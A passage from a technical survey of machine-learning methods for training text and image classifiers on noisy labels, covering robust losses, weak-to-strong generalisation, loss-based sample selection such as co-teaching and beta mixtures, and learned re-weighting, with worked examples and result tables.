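where r_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. With two classes and s = 0.1, the model aims for a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. This barely changes the pull of a surprising label (−0.92 instead of −0.97 for "Lacks depth"), but it stops the pull once the model reaches 0.95. Averaged over many similar texts, smoothing has the same effect as adding uniform errors at a rate of s(K − 1)/K. Backward correction, which gives the other labels negative weight, moves the target in the opposite direction. Any benefit of smoothing under noise must therefore come from limiting the model's confidence,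 and not from undoing the errors.

In bootstrapping, which Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014, the model's own prediction replaces a share α of the recorded label. The soft version, one of two, uses the predicted probabilities. If the program treats them as constants, the gradient is (1 − α)(p_k − r_k), so every example's influence shrinks by the same factor and the loss cannot single out wrong labels.

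The hard version uses the predicted class. If a review is labelled positive but the model predicts negative, the target probability of "positive" is 1 − α, and training moves p towards it. If α is below 0.5, p passes 0.5 on the way, so the prediction changes to "positive", the target becomes 1, and the model memorises the label. If α is above 0.5, p settles at 1 − α and the prediction stays negative, which is right for "Lacks depth" and wrong for the thriller review.

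### The early-learning regulariser

Liu and colleagues, whose proof for linear classifiers described how correct labels win at first, built a loss on that result. For each example, the program keeps a running average t of the model's past predictions:

t_new = β t_old + (1 − β) p

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and p and t each hold one probability per class. The loss adds to cross-entropy the term

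λ log(1 − Σ_k p_k t_k)

with a strength λ that the developer sets. The sum is large when the current prediction agrees with the earlier ones, and the logarithm then becomes strongly negative, so training rewards agreement. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the statistical distance between prediction and target, but the model overfitted the targets.

The extra term adds λg_k to the gradient on the score of class k, where

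g_k = p_k (Σ_j p_j t_j − t_k) / (1 − Σ_j p_j t_j)

When there are two classes and the target equals the current prediction, this simplifies to g = ½ − p for the recorded class. The table compares the three methods on the reviews, with s = 0.1, α = 0.75 and λ = 3. A positive number means that training lowers the "positive" score.

| Review | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Hard bootstrapping | Early-learning regulariser |
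|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...under-appreciated little gem..." | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −1.46 |
| "Lacks depth" (mislabelled) | −0.97 | −0.92 | −0.22 | +0.44 |
| "Ruined every other thriller for me..." (rare) | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.20 | +0.40 |

Unlike a discount, the regulariser keeps the gradient from well-learned examples large, so they still influence the model late in training. It also reverses the gradient from labels that contradict the model's early predictions. The reversal is worse than a discount for the rare review, whose correct label contradicts those predictions, because it trains the model towards the wrong answer.

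On photographs, the regulariser did best of the methods that change only the loss or the labels. Liu and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from Zhang and Sabuncu, who used noisy validation labels to choose when to stop training, so the cross-entropy row already includes early stopping. All figures are test accuracy with 40% wrong labels.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, single-flip | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, single-flip |
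|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 42.7 |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0 | 45.5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Bootstrapping | 82.2 | 81.2 | 47.7 | 45.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1 | 76.7 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Early-learning regulariser | 89.2 | 90.1 | 68.3 | 73.3 |

Generalised cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 when some cats were labelled as dogs and some trucks as cars. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network can become confident in a wrong label when the classes look alike. A loss that discounts surprising labels does not discount a wrong label that the model finds plausible, and keyword rules produce many such labels. The gains are also smaller on natural errors. On a million clothing photographs labelled from the surrounding web text, with about 38.5% of the labels wrong, cross-entropy scored 69.1%, generalised cross-entropy 69.8% and the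 regulariser 72.9%.

### Robust losses on text

In 2017, Ghosh and colleagues tested mean absolute error on four text datasets, using small networks without pre-training. They averaged each result over six runs and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test data. Each cell gives the accuracy with cross-entropy, then with mean absolute error. IMDB has only two classes, so its noise rates are half those in the column headings.

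| Dataset | Correct labels | 30% uniform errors | 60% uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 news, 50 classes | 91.3 / 87.3 | 87.4 / 86.9 | 79.1 / 86.4 |
| Reuters newswire, 46 classes | 78.4 / 80.8 | 69.1 / 75.5 | 46.7 / 63.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | 80.1 / 78.9 | 75.7 / 77.5 | 64.4 / 73.2 |
| IMDB, 2 classes | 88.1 / 88.1 | 77.3 / 85.0 | 64.7 / 73.5 |

Mean absolute error clearly beat cross-entropy at high noise rates. On RCV1, it scored 4 points lower with correct labels and was still slightly behind when 30% of the labels were wrong. It coped with dozens of classes here, unlike on CIFAR-100, perhaps because these networks have few layers and take word features as input. The paper does not mention early stopping, which alone might have recovered much of the performance that cross-entropy lost to wrong labels.

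The advantage mostly disappears when developers fine-tune a pre-trained model and stop early. In 2022 tests by Zhu and colleagues, four techniques, including label smoothing, added little to early-stopped BERT. They also did not make it easier to tell wrong labels from correct ones by their losses.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) tried generalised cross-entropy on language models of the GPT-4 family and found no improvement over cross-entropy, though they did not tune it fully. Their training labels came from a smaller model, so the errors were systematic. Discounting labels the model finds unlikely should help least with errors of this kind.

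### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. They did this for each of 22 text datasets, all converted to two-class tasks.

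They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered. In a later experiment on science questions, for example, the supervisor scored 64.7%. The larger model scored 77.9% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 93.4% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points, or 46%.

To stop the larger model from copying its supervisor's mistakes, they added a confidence term:

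(1 − α) × cross-entropy with the supervisor's label + α × cross-entropy with the strong model's own predicted class

The sum equals cross-entropy with a mixed target, so it is the same as hard bootstrapping. The share α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. The gradual rise gives the model time to learn the task before its own predictions start to influence the target. By the calculation above, an α of 0.75 is enough to keep the model from memorising a label to which it assigns a very low probability.

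With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. The term also made clean validation labels less important. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training at the best point on correct labels, rather than on the supervisor's labels, raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points without the term but only about 5 with it. Small students did slightly worse with the term than with ordinary training, as one would expect if their own predictions were not much better than the labels.

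Later tests on openly available models found smaller and less reliable gains. Lang, Huang and Li (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Cross-entropy | With confidence term | Reverse divergence | Correct labels |
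|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 89.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 89.7 |

The confidence term helped in four of the six cases and made no difference in one. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it left the strong model less accurate than its supervisor. This may be because the strong model had learned little of the task from those labels (65.9% accuracy without the term), so the term made it more certain of poor predictions.

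The reverse divergence beat cross-entropy in all six cases, though twice by half a point or less. Ordinary cross-entropy measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label's, and the reverse version swaps their roles. With two classes, if the supervisor gives the recorded label a probability t, the gradient on its score is

p(1 − p) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(t/(1 − t))]

The factor p(1 − p) means that this loss also re-weights examples implicitly. If the supervisor is 90% sure that "Lacks depth" is positive and the student gives that label a probability of 0.03, the gradient is −0.17, compared with −0.87 for cross-entropy. The formula doesn't work for a label with a probability of exactly 1, because the second logarithm becomes infinite. Replacing the infinite value with a large constant makes the reverse cross-entropy a multiple of mean absolute error.

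*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also found that reverse cross-entropy consistently beat standard cross-entropy, using GPT-2 models of several sizes on a dataset about harmless chatbot replies. The confidence term helped only slightly in these experiments. It had a weight of 0.2, which would delay memorisation but not prevent it, according to the calculation for hard bootstrapping.

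Choosing which labels to train on may work better than changing the loss. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal state whether its answer was correct, using labelled questions from a different dataset. They then used only the answers rated most likely to be correct as training labels. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, a weak model with an average accuracy of 52.6% provided the labels for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The Qwen model scored 86.0% when trained on randomly chosen answers, 85.7% on those in which the weak model was most confident, 87.1% on those the small network rated highest and 87.0% on correct labels. In this experiment, the weak model's confidence was no better than random choice for selecting labels, but its internal state held useful information.

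The tests of the confidence term give little evidence about rare classes, because Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets and set the cut-off for the strong model's own predictions so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive. Related losses that reward confidence did badly in their trials when one class was much larger than the other. For unbalanced data, they suggest setting the cut-off from the class shares in the weak model's predictions. But if the weak model mistakes rare cases for common ones, the rare class's share will be too low, and the confidence term would push the strong model to repeat the mistake.

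## Weights computed from each example's loss or confidence

The methods in this section measure each example's loss, or the model's confidence, during training and compute an explicit weight from it. Unlike a robust loss, which applies one fixed formula to every example, these methods can make an example's weight depend on the distribution of the other examples' losses.

### The small-loss rule as an argument

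The small-loss rule, which trusts low-loss examples and suspects the rest, rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A network learns the patterns that many correct labels share before it fits individual wrong labels.
2. For part of training, therefore, wrong labels have high losses.
3. An example with a high loss therefore has a wrong label.
4. Training should leave such examples out, or give them little weight.

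For random errors, there is good evidence for the first two steps. Tänzer and colleagues relied on them when they split BERT's training examples into two groups by loss and found nearly all the planted errors. The third step is the converse of the second, so it does not follow from it. Whether it holds depends on how many correct labels also have high losses.

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 10,000 texts, including 200 rare ones with correct labels. Suppose also that a cut-off on the loss flags 90% of the wrongly labelled texts, 90% of the rare texts and 2% of the other correctly labelled texts.

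| Noise rate | Wrong labels above the cut-off | Rare correct texts above it | Other correct texts above it | Share of these labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 180 | 156 | 84% |
| 2% | 180 | 180 | 192 | 33% |

At a noise rate of 20%, deleting every example above the cut-off reduces the share of wrong labels to 2.5%. At a noise rate of 2%, two thirds of the deleted labels are correct. In both cases the rare group shrinks from 200 texts to 20, which would hardly change overall accuracy.

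The second step can fail too. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on the fixed output of DINOv2, a pre-trained image model, and compared the losses of correct and planted wrong labels. The two distributions overlapped by 53% to 61%. The overlap was largest when 40% of the labels had been moved to a similar class, such as melanoma recorded as an ordinary mole. If the two groups were equally large, the best cut-off at 61% overlap would sort about 70% of the examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In text, wrong labels from keyword rules are also hard to separate by loss, because BERT learns them about as early as the correct ones.

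### Co-teaching

The simplest way to apply the rule is to keep a fixed share of each batch. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, do this with two networks that have the same design but different random starting values. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the examples that the other one picked.

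After epoch T, each network keeps a share 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1) of each batch, where τ is the noise rate, which the method assumes is known. The share starts at 100%, when the losses do little to distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, and falls over ten epochs, before the networks have memorised the errors. With 45% wrong labels and batches of 128, each network eventually passes on about 70 examples. The share is the same even for a batch with no errors, so setting τ too high discards the hardest correct examples.

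The second network is meant to stop errors from accumulating. A network that selects its own training data fits any wrongly labelled example it selects, which lowers that example's loss and makes the network select it again. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. The table gives test accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. The middle column is for self-paced MentorNet, an earlier method in which a single network selects examples by its own losses.

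| Planted errors | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 94.1 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| 50% uniform | 66.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| 45% single-flip | 56.5 | 80.9 | 87.6 |

Most of the gain comes from selection, and the second network adds between 0.5 and 7 points. Ordinary training had no early stopping here, so both methods look better than they would in practice. Forward correction with an estimated transition matrix beat co-teaching at 20% errors, reaching 98.8% accuracy, but fell to 0.2% with single flips.

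Errors by real annotators are harder to handle. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, list results on CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by people. Co-teaching beat cross-entropy by about 4 points when 17% to 18% of the labels were wrong, but when 40% were wrong, co-teaching scored 62.3% and cross-entropy 67.7%. On CIFAR-100, also with 40% of labels wrong, co-teaching scored 40.5% and cross-entropy 47.8%.

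### Turning a loss into a probability with a beta mixture

A mixture model replaces the fixed share with a probability for each example. Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe (2021), in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*, train a text classifier normally for 6 to 20 epochs, then rescale all the training losses to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the losses come from two groups, correct and wrong labels, and that each group follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve on that interval. Its height at a loss ℓ is proportional to

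ℓ^(α−1) × (1 − ℓ)^(β−1)

where α and β set the shape. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation finds the two shapes and the size of each group. It alternates between estimating which group each loss belongs to and refitting the curves to those estimates. No step needs a clean label. Bayes' rule then gives

P(label correct | ℓ) = λ_c f_c(ℓ) / [λ_c f_c(ℓ) + λ_n f_n(ℓ)]

where f_c and f_n are the curves for correct and wrong labels, and λ_c and λ_n are the group sizes.

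Suppose the largest loss in a dataset is 5, and the algorithm estimates that 80% of the labels are correct, with losses that follow the curve 6(1 − ℓ)⁵, and 20% are wrong, with losses that follow the curve 20ℓ³(1 − ℓ). The table applies these invented curves to the reviews from earlier sections.

| Review | Loss | Rescaled | λ_c f_c | λ_n f_n | Probability that the label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
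| "...under-appreciated little gem..." | 0.02 | 0.00 | 4.71 | 0.00 | 100% |
| "of how horrible we are..." (ambiguous) | 0.69 | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.01 | 99.6% |
| "Ruined every other thriller..." (rare) | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 12% |
| "Lacks depth" (mislabelled) | 3.51 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 3% |

A probability of 12% may be accurate as an average over all reviews with a loss of 3, but the thriller review's label is correct. The mixture has no third group for correct labels on unusual texts. It does adjust to the noise rate. If the wrong-label group made up 5% of the data and the curves stayed the same, the last two probabilities would be 40% and 12%.

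Garg and colleagues use the probability that a label is correct in a loss with two parts. The first part trains a small extra network that, like a noise layer, predicts the recorded label, but from the classifier's output or internal representation. The second part is the classifier's cross-entropy multiplied by this probability. A hard version rounds the probability to 0 or 1. In the example, rounding removes from the second part every label to which the model gives a probability below about 10%.

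The tests used small networks that were not pre-trained language models, on the TREC questions and the AG-News articles. In the last two rows, the label errors were in questions containing "how" or "what". Each cell gives the test accuracy at the best validation epoch, then at the last epoch.

| Data, 40% errors | Network | Ordinary training | Soft weights | Hard weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, random | Reads word by word | 79.6 / 54.8 | 83.4 / 82.4 | 83.0 / 79.4 |
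| TREC, random | Convolutional | 82.2 / 67.2 | 77.0 / 74.6 | 81.4 / 81.4 |
| AG-News, random | Reads word by word | 89.3 / 85.6 | 90.3 / 90.2 | 90.3 / 90.3 |
| AG-News, random | Convolutional | 89.2 / 71.3 | 86.6 / 83.1 | 88.3 / 85.1 |
| TREC, tied to words | Reads word by word | 76.0 / 59.0 | 79.2 / 60.0 | 79.0 / 80.0 |
| TREC, tied to words | Convolutional | 78.8 / 61.6 | 81.8 / 69.8 | 80.6 / 76.4 |

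The weights mainly prevent the collapse late in training. Compared with ordinary training stopped at its best epoch, weighted training scores up to 4 points higher in some rows and up to 5 points lower in others. When label errors were tied to words, hard weights prevented all of the decline in the network that reads word by word, while soft weights prevented little or none of it.

The least encouraging results came from a test on AG-News in which the errors were tied to the news agencies AP and Reuters. Errors in 7.8% to 18.6% of the labels lowered the word-by-word network's accuracy by 7 to 17 points, and the weights changed accuracy by less than a point in every case. The network probably learned to associate the agencies' names with the wrong labels, so those labels had low losses when Garg and colleagues fitted the mixture.

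### Weights from an optimisation problem

Kumar and Amid (2021), in *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, derive weights without assuming any distribution of losses. For each batch of n examples with losses L_i, they look for the weights that make the total weighted loss as small as possible:

minimise Σ_i w_i L_i, where all w_i ≥ 0, Σ_i w_i = 1 and D(w, u) ≤ δ

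Without the last condition, the solution would put all the weight on the easiest example. D measures how far the weights are from u, which gives every example 1/n, and δ limits that distance. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i w_i log(n w_i), one can solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, λ for the distance limit and μ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to w_i to zero gives

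L_i + λ[log(n w_i) + 1] + μ = 0

and solving for w_i gives

w_i = exp(−L_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(−L_j/λ)

The developer sets λ directly instead of δ, and a large λ keeps the weights nearly equal. Swapping w and u in the divergence gives weights proportional to 1/(L_i + μ), which fall more slowly as the loss grows.

For cross-entropy, exp(−L_i/λ) equals the model's probability of the recorded label raised to the power 1/λ. This is the hidden weight of generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/λ, except that the weights in a batch must add up to 1. With λ = 2, the weights in a batch of the ordinary, mislabelled and rare reviews are 0.71, 0.12 and 0.16. If the batch contained only the last two, their weights would be 0.44 and 0.56, so an example's weight depends on which others are in its batch.

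Changing "minimise" to "maximise" over the weights gives the standard method of distributionally robust optimisation, which puts the most weight on the examples with the highest losses to protect groups on which the model does badly. The developer has to decide whether a high loss marks an error or a neglected group. Kumar and Amid, who minimise, illustrate their method on 1,000 points in two crescent shapes with 30% of the labels flipped. A small network without weights had overfitted by epoch 20, while one with weights applied from epoch 6 kept a sensible boundary. Neither crescent contains a rare subgroup, so the example cannot show how much minimising could harm one.

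The same approach can also weight the possible labels of each example. With one measure of distance, the result is hard bootstrapping.

### Masking entity labels by type of error

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) applied such weights to data labelled by language models. The task was to find names in text, where every token (a word or part of a word) gets a label, and most get O, for "outside any name". They had gpt-oss-120b and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model annotate four datasets with various prompts, and chose three sets of labels for each dataset. The F1 of these sets against expert labels ranged from 60.7 to 85.0.

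Models trained on a language model's labels hardly improve on the language model itself. On OntoNotes, a dataset with 18 types of name, XLM-RoBERTa scored 65.5 when trained on the language model's labels and 82.0 when trained on expert labels, while prompting the language model directly scored 66.2. The language model had also missed about 79% of the names that the trained models missed in the test sets.

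The method gives each token a weight of 0 or 1. If the model's prediction agrees with the recorded label, the weight is 1. Otherwise the token joins one of these groups:

- **Suspected missing names:** the recorded label is O, and the model predicts a name.
- **Suspected wrong names:** the recorded label is a name, and the model predicts O or another type of name.

A beta mixture fitted to the model's confidence in its predictions sets a cut-off for the chosen group. Training starts with 150 steps without masking, then uses a preset cut-off and refits the mixture after epochs 1, 3 and 6. According to the published equations, a token whose label disagrees with the model's prediction stays in training if the model's confidence is above the cut-off and is dropped if it is below. The small-loss rule would do the opposite, because a label that the model confidently contradicts has the highest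 loss. The paper does not explain this choice, so a developer should check which tokens the released code drops before copying it.

The table shows DistilBERT's F1 on expert test labels. Each figure is an average over three sets of machine labels, with three seeds per set. BC5CDR contains biomedical texts with chemicals and diseases marked, NoiseBench is a part of CoNLL-2003, and Wikigold comes from Wikipedia.

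| Dataset | Cross-entropy | One mask for all disagreements | Mask for missing names | Mask for wrong names | Both masks, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.1 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

With the best mask for each dataset, the reported gain is 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset, and the largest gain on a single set of labels is 4.6 points, on Wikigold. But a developer would have to choose the mask in advance, and the best one on Wikigold was a narrower mask, for names that the model predicts are not names (63.5). The paper recommends the mask for missing names as the default, which gains 0.65 points on average over the four datasets but loses 0.2 on NoiseBench. With XLM-RoBERTa, the same mask gains 0.9 on average. The best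 mask was the one aimed at the most common type of error in 9 of the 12 sets of labels, but identifying that type requires some clean labels.

Generalised cross-entropy, focal loss and two other published losses scored within a point of cross-entropy on every dataset when used to train DistilBERT. On NoiseBench, masking exactly the mislabelled tokens worked almost as well as training on clean data, but doing so requires the expert labels. Masking is therefore sound, and the difficulty is finding the mislabelled tokens.

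### Did the BC5CDR drop come from losing rare names?

Using one mask for all disagreements lowered F1 on BC5CDR by 5.2 points. Merdjanovska and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between O, the label for tokens outside any name, and the other labels. Confidence is distributed differently for disagreements on O tokens and on name tokens, so a shared cut-off removes many correct labels and keeps many wrong ones.

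The strongest evidence that the single mask removes correct labels is a control experiment on expert labels, where nearly everything it removed must have been correct. The mask lowered the score on BC5CDR from 83.6 to 74.2, a bigger drop than with machine labels, and lowered scores on the other three datasets by 4 to 6 points. With XLM-RoBERTa, the score on OntoNotes fell from 82.0 to 56.4.

Several facts suggest that much of the drop in score came from masking names. Between 49% and 63% of the annotation errors in BC5CDR are missed names, so tokens that do carry a name label are relatively trustworthy, and masking them mostly wastes good data. Name tokens are also so scarce that training could collapse for lack of names to learn from, so the researchers switched masking off whenever the model predicted too few names in a batch. On BC5CDR, the standard deviation of scores between seeds was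 2 to 6 points with the single mask and 0.3 or less with cross-entropy, which would make sense if some runs came close to such a collapse.

But removing name tokens doesn't explain the whole drop. The mask for wrong names, with its own cut-off, also removes them, and it lowered the score by only 0.8 points on the machine labels and 1.3 on the expert ones. A larger drop seems to require a cut-off that doesn't suit the name tokens, or the removal of too many tokens at once. Masking both groups with separate cut-offs also did worse than cross-entropy on BC5CDR, and the paper reports that in one NoiseBench experiment this removed more than twice as many tokens as the two single masks did in total.

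The claim that rare names in particular caused the drop has not been tested. The study does not report how many masked tokens were correct, whether they were names or O, or whether they belonged to uncommon diseases and chemicals. The large fall on OntoNotes, which has the most types of name, is consistent with the claim. Scores for each type, and the share of names found at each frequency, would settle the question.

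### When the model has already memorised the errors

All these weights depend on when in training they are computed. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned image models on CIFAR-10 photographs, 40% of which people had mislabelled. After two epochs, the loss separated wrong from correct labels with an AUC of 0.98. After forty epochs, the model predicted 99% of the wrong labels and the AUC was 0.76. On text, the loss barely separated wrong from correct labels by then, with an average AUC of 0.56 over nine settings.

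Their method uses the gradient instead. For a recorded label with probability p, the gradient on the model's parameters is (1 − p) multiplied by a direction that depends on the text and the label. Memorising the label shrinks the first factor to almost nothing but leaves the direction. The audit works as follows:

1. For each example, compute the gradient on part of the last four blocks of layers, take absolute values and divide by their sum. This removes the factor 1 − p and leaves a pattern showing where the example would change the network.
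2. Average the patterns of all examples with the same recorded label.
3. Find the other class whose average pattern is most similar to the example's, and recompute the example's pattern as if it had that label.
4. Flag the example if it fits the new class better than its recorded one.

The researchers tested this in 22 image settings and on text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on AG-News articles with 37.8% human errors and on three sentence tasks with 40% uniform errors. They also fine-tuned a Qwen3 model, but only on the AG-News articles. The average AUC was 0.95 on images and 0.72 on text, where it was still better than any other score that uses only the final model. Retraining without the flagged examples gained 11.5 points on average on images, but they report no such retraining on text. Once the models had memorised the errors, the audit usually flagged only 1% to 12% of the examples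 in the three sentence tasks, so it missed most of the errors.

On images, the audit mainly missed errors between similar classes. It may also wrongly flag rare examples, because a correctly labelled example that lacks the features its class shares may fit another class better. Li and colleagues found that the audit flagged at most 1.0% of the correct labels when the training set had no errors, but none of their tests included a very small class.

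### Separate scores for the recorded label and its replacement

Many methods replace a suspect label instead of discarding it. A typical rule mixes the recorded label with the model's prediction, using the probability from a mixture model as the recorded label's share. Fan and Li point out that when a label is in doubt, this rule gives more weight to the model's prediction, although the model learned from the same wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 photographs with human labelling errors, the model's predictions for the examples whose labels looked most reliable matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but were correct only 74.7% of the time.

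Their remedy scores the recorded label and the model's replacement separately. The recorded label's weight is its reliability, s, which combines its loss, the agreement of two networks, and how stable the example's nearest neighbours are from layer to layer. The replacement's weight is (1 − s) × c, where c is the model's confidence in it. The example's total weight is the sum of the two, with a minimum of 0.2, so an example counts for little if both labels look unreliable.

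This still fails when the model is confidently wrong about a text. Suppose the thriller review has s = 0.12 and the model is 95% sure that it is negative. The replacement's weight is 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.84, and the new training target is 17% positive. The same calculation for "Lacks depth", with s = 0.03 and a confidence of 97%, gives 6%. The method corrects the wrong label on "Lacks depth", but it also changes the thriller review's correct label to a mostly negative target. The minimum weight doesn't help, because it applies to the new target rather than the recorded label.

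Fan and Li tested the method only on images, including three large collections labelled from the web. Adding it to existing methods raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.2 points on average on the CIFAR datasets, and from 74.8% to 77.6% on a set of clothing photographs. The re-weighting contributed little. On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform label errors, the other parts of the method raised accuracy from 75.7% to 76.9%, and the example weights added another 0.06 points.

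### Weights that confirm themselves

In ordinary training, an example the model gets wrong has a large gradient, which tends to correct the mistake. Loss-based weights remove that correction. The table shows how strongly training pushes on the thriller review's correct label under the mixture weights from the worked example above.

| Model's probability of the correct label | Push under cross-entropy | Weight from the mixture | Push with the weight |
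|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

If similar reviews raise the probability the model gives the example's label to 20%, the example regains nearly all its influence. Otherwise the probability stays near 5%, where the example's weight is too small to change the prediction. The model then still gets the example wrong, and its loss is still high when the weights are next computed, so the low weight looks justified.

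*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested co-teaching on photographs of skin conditions in which 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. Co-teaching kept almost all the correct examples of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correct example of two small classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Some correct examples in the small classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones. Using a second network did not prevent this, presumably because both networks had seen too few examples of these classes. DISC, a method that sets a separate threshold for each example, also discarded every correct example of one of the two classes.

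One remedy researchers have tried is a warm-up period, in which the model trains on all the labels before any weighting begins, so that it has a chance to learn the small groups. The entity study's warm-up of 150 steps covers only about half an epoch of BC5CDR with batches of 16, and BERT may need many more steps to learn a small class. But a warm-up long enough for the rarest groups may also be long enough for the model to memorise errors.

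Recomputing the weights during training can bring an excluded example back. Merdjanovska and colleagues refit their cut-offs three times, and Kumar and Amid compute new weights for every batch. This works when the model has since learned something relevant from other examples. A text with no similar texts in the data will get the same low weight again. A minimum weight keeps such a text in training, but it also keeps wrongly labelled examples. With a minimum of 0.2 on the recorded label, the push would rise from 0.12 to 0.19 on the thriller review and from 0.03 to 0.19 on "Lacks depth".

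Comparing examples only within their own class addresses the problem more directly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Ranking-based Sample Selection for Weakly Supervised Class-imbalanced Text Classification*, do this for texts labelled by keyword rules. They train a classifier with early stopping, then score each text by its margin, computed from probabilities. Choosing the best-scoring texts overall would fill the batches with common classes, so they choose the best from each recorded class and from the texts each rule covers.

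Suppose two texts are labelled as a rare class, one correctly, with a score of 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85, and one wrongly, with a score of 0.01 − 0.97 = −0.96. Ranking all examples together would exclude both, but ranking within the class would favour the correctly labelled one. Song and colleagues also require a minimum score to limit the wrong labels that ranking within classes lets in, but any minimum above −0.85 would exclude both texts again.

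Song and colleagues tested the method on news topics, Yelp reviews, question types and relations between chemicals and proteins, and report F1 scores 2% to 57.8% higher than those of existing methods. The range is wide partly because some of those methods do badly when classes are imbalanced. For example, the F1 of COSINE, which trains on its own confident predictions, fell from 85.4 on balanced news data to 57.4 when the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest. Song and colleagues used a small network to score the texts even when training RoBERTa, because a large model can overfit the label errors within a few steps.

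Ranking examples or setting thresholds separately for each class protects only groups that have their own label. The thriller review is labelled "positive", along with thousands of ordinary reviews, and ranks near the bottom of that class. To protect it, a developer would need to know that praise phrased as complaint forms a group, and a model that gives the whole group low weight gives no sign that the group exists. Recording the share of each class kept after every epoch would at least reveal a class that has dropped out, as the two skin conditions did. To find groups inside a class, someone has to read a sample of the texts with the lowest weights.

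## Weights learned from a small trusted set or an outside model

The methods in this section use information from outside the noisy data to tell wrong labels from neglected kinds of text. This information comes from either a small trusted set or a language model that was not given the training labels.

### Learning to re-weight

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argue that the best weights are those that make the model do well on a small set of correctly labelled examples. Finding them exactly would mean training a new model for every choice of weights, so the method looks only one step ahead. For each batch:

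1. Draw some training examples and some trusted ones.
2. Give each training example i a trial weight ε_i, starting at zero.
3. Write the provisional step that training would take with these weights: θ̂ = θ − α Σ_i ε_i g_i. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the step size, and g_i for the gradient of example i's loss.
4. Compute the average loss on the trusted examples at θ̂, and how fast it falls as each ε_i rises from zero.
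5. Use that rate as the example's weight, set negative rates to zero, and divide by the total so that the weights in the batch add up to 1.
6. Go back to θ and take a real step with these weights.

The provisional step doesn't move the model, because all the trial weights are zero. It only lets the program work out what a small increase in each weight would do. Write V for the average trusted loss and g_v for its gradient. By the chain rule,

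∂V(θ̂)/∂ε_i = g_v · ∂θ̂/∂ε_i = −α g_v · g_i

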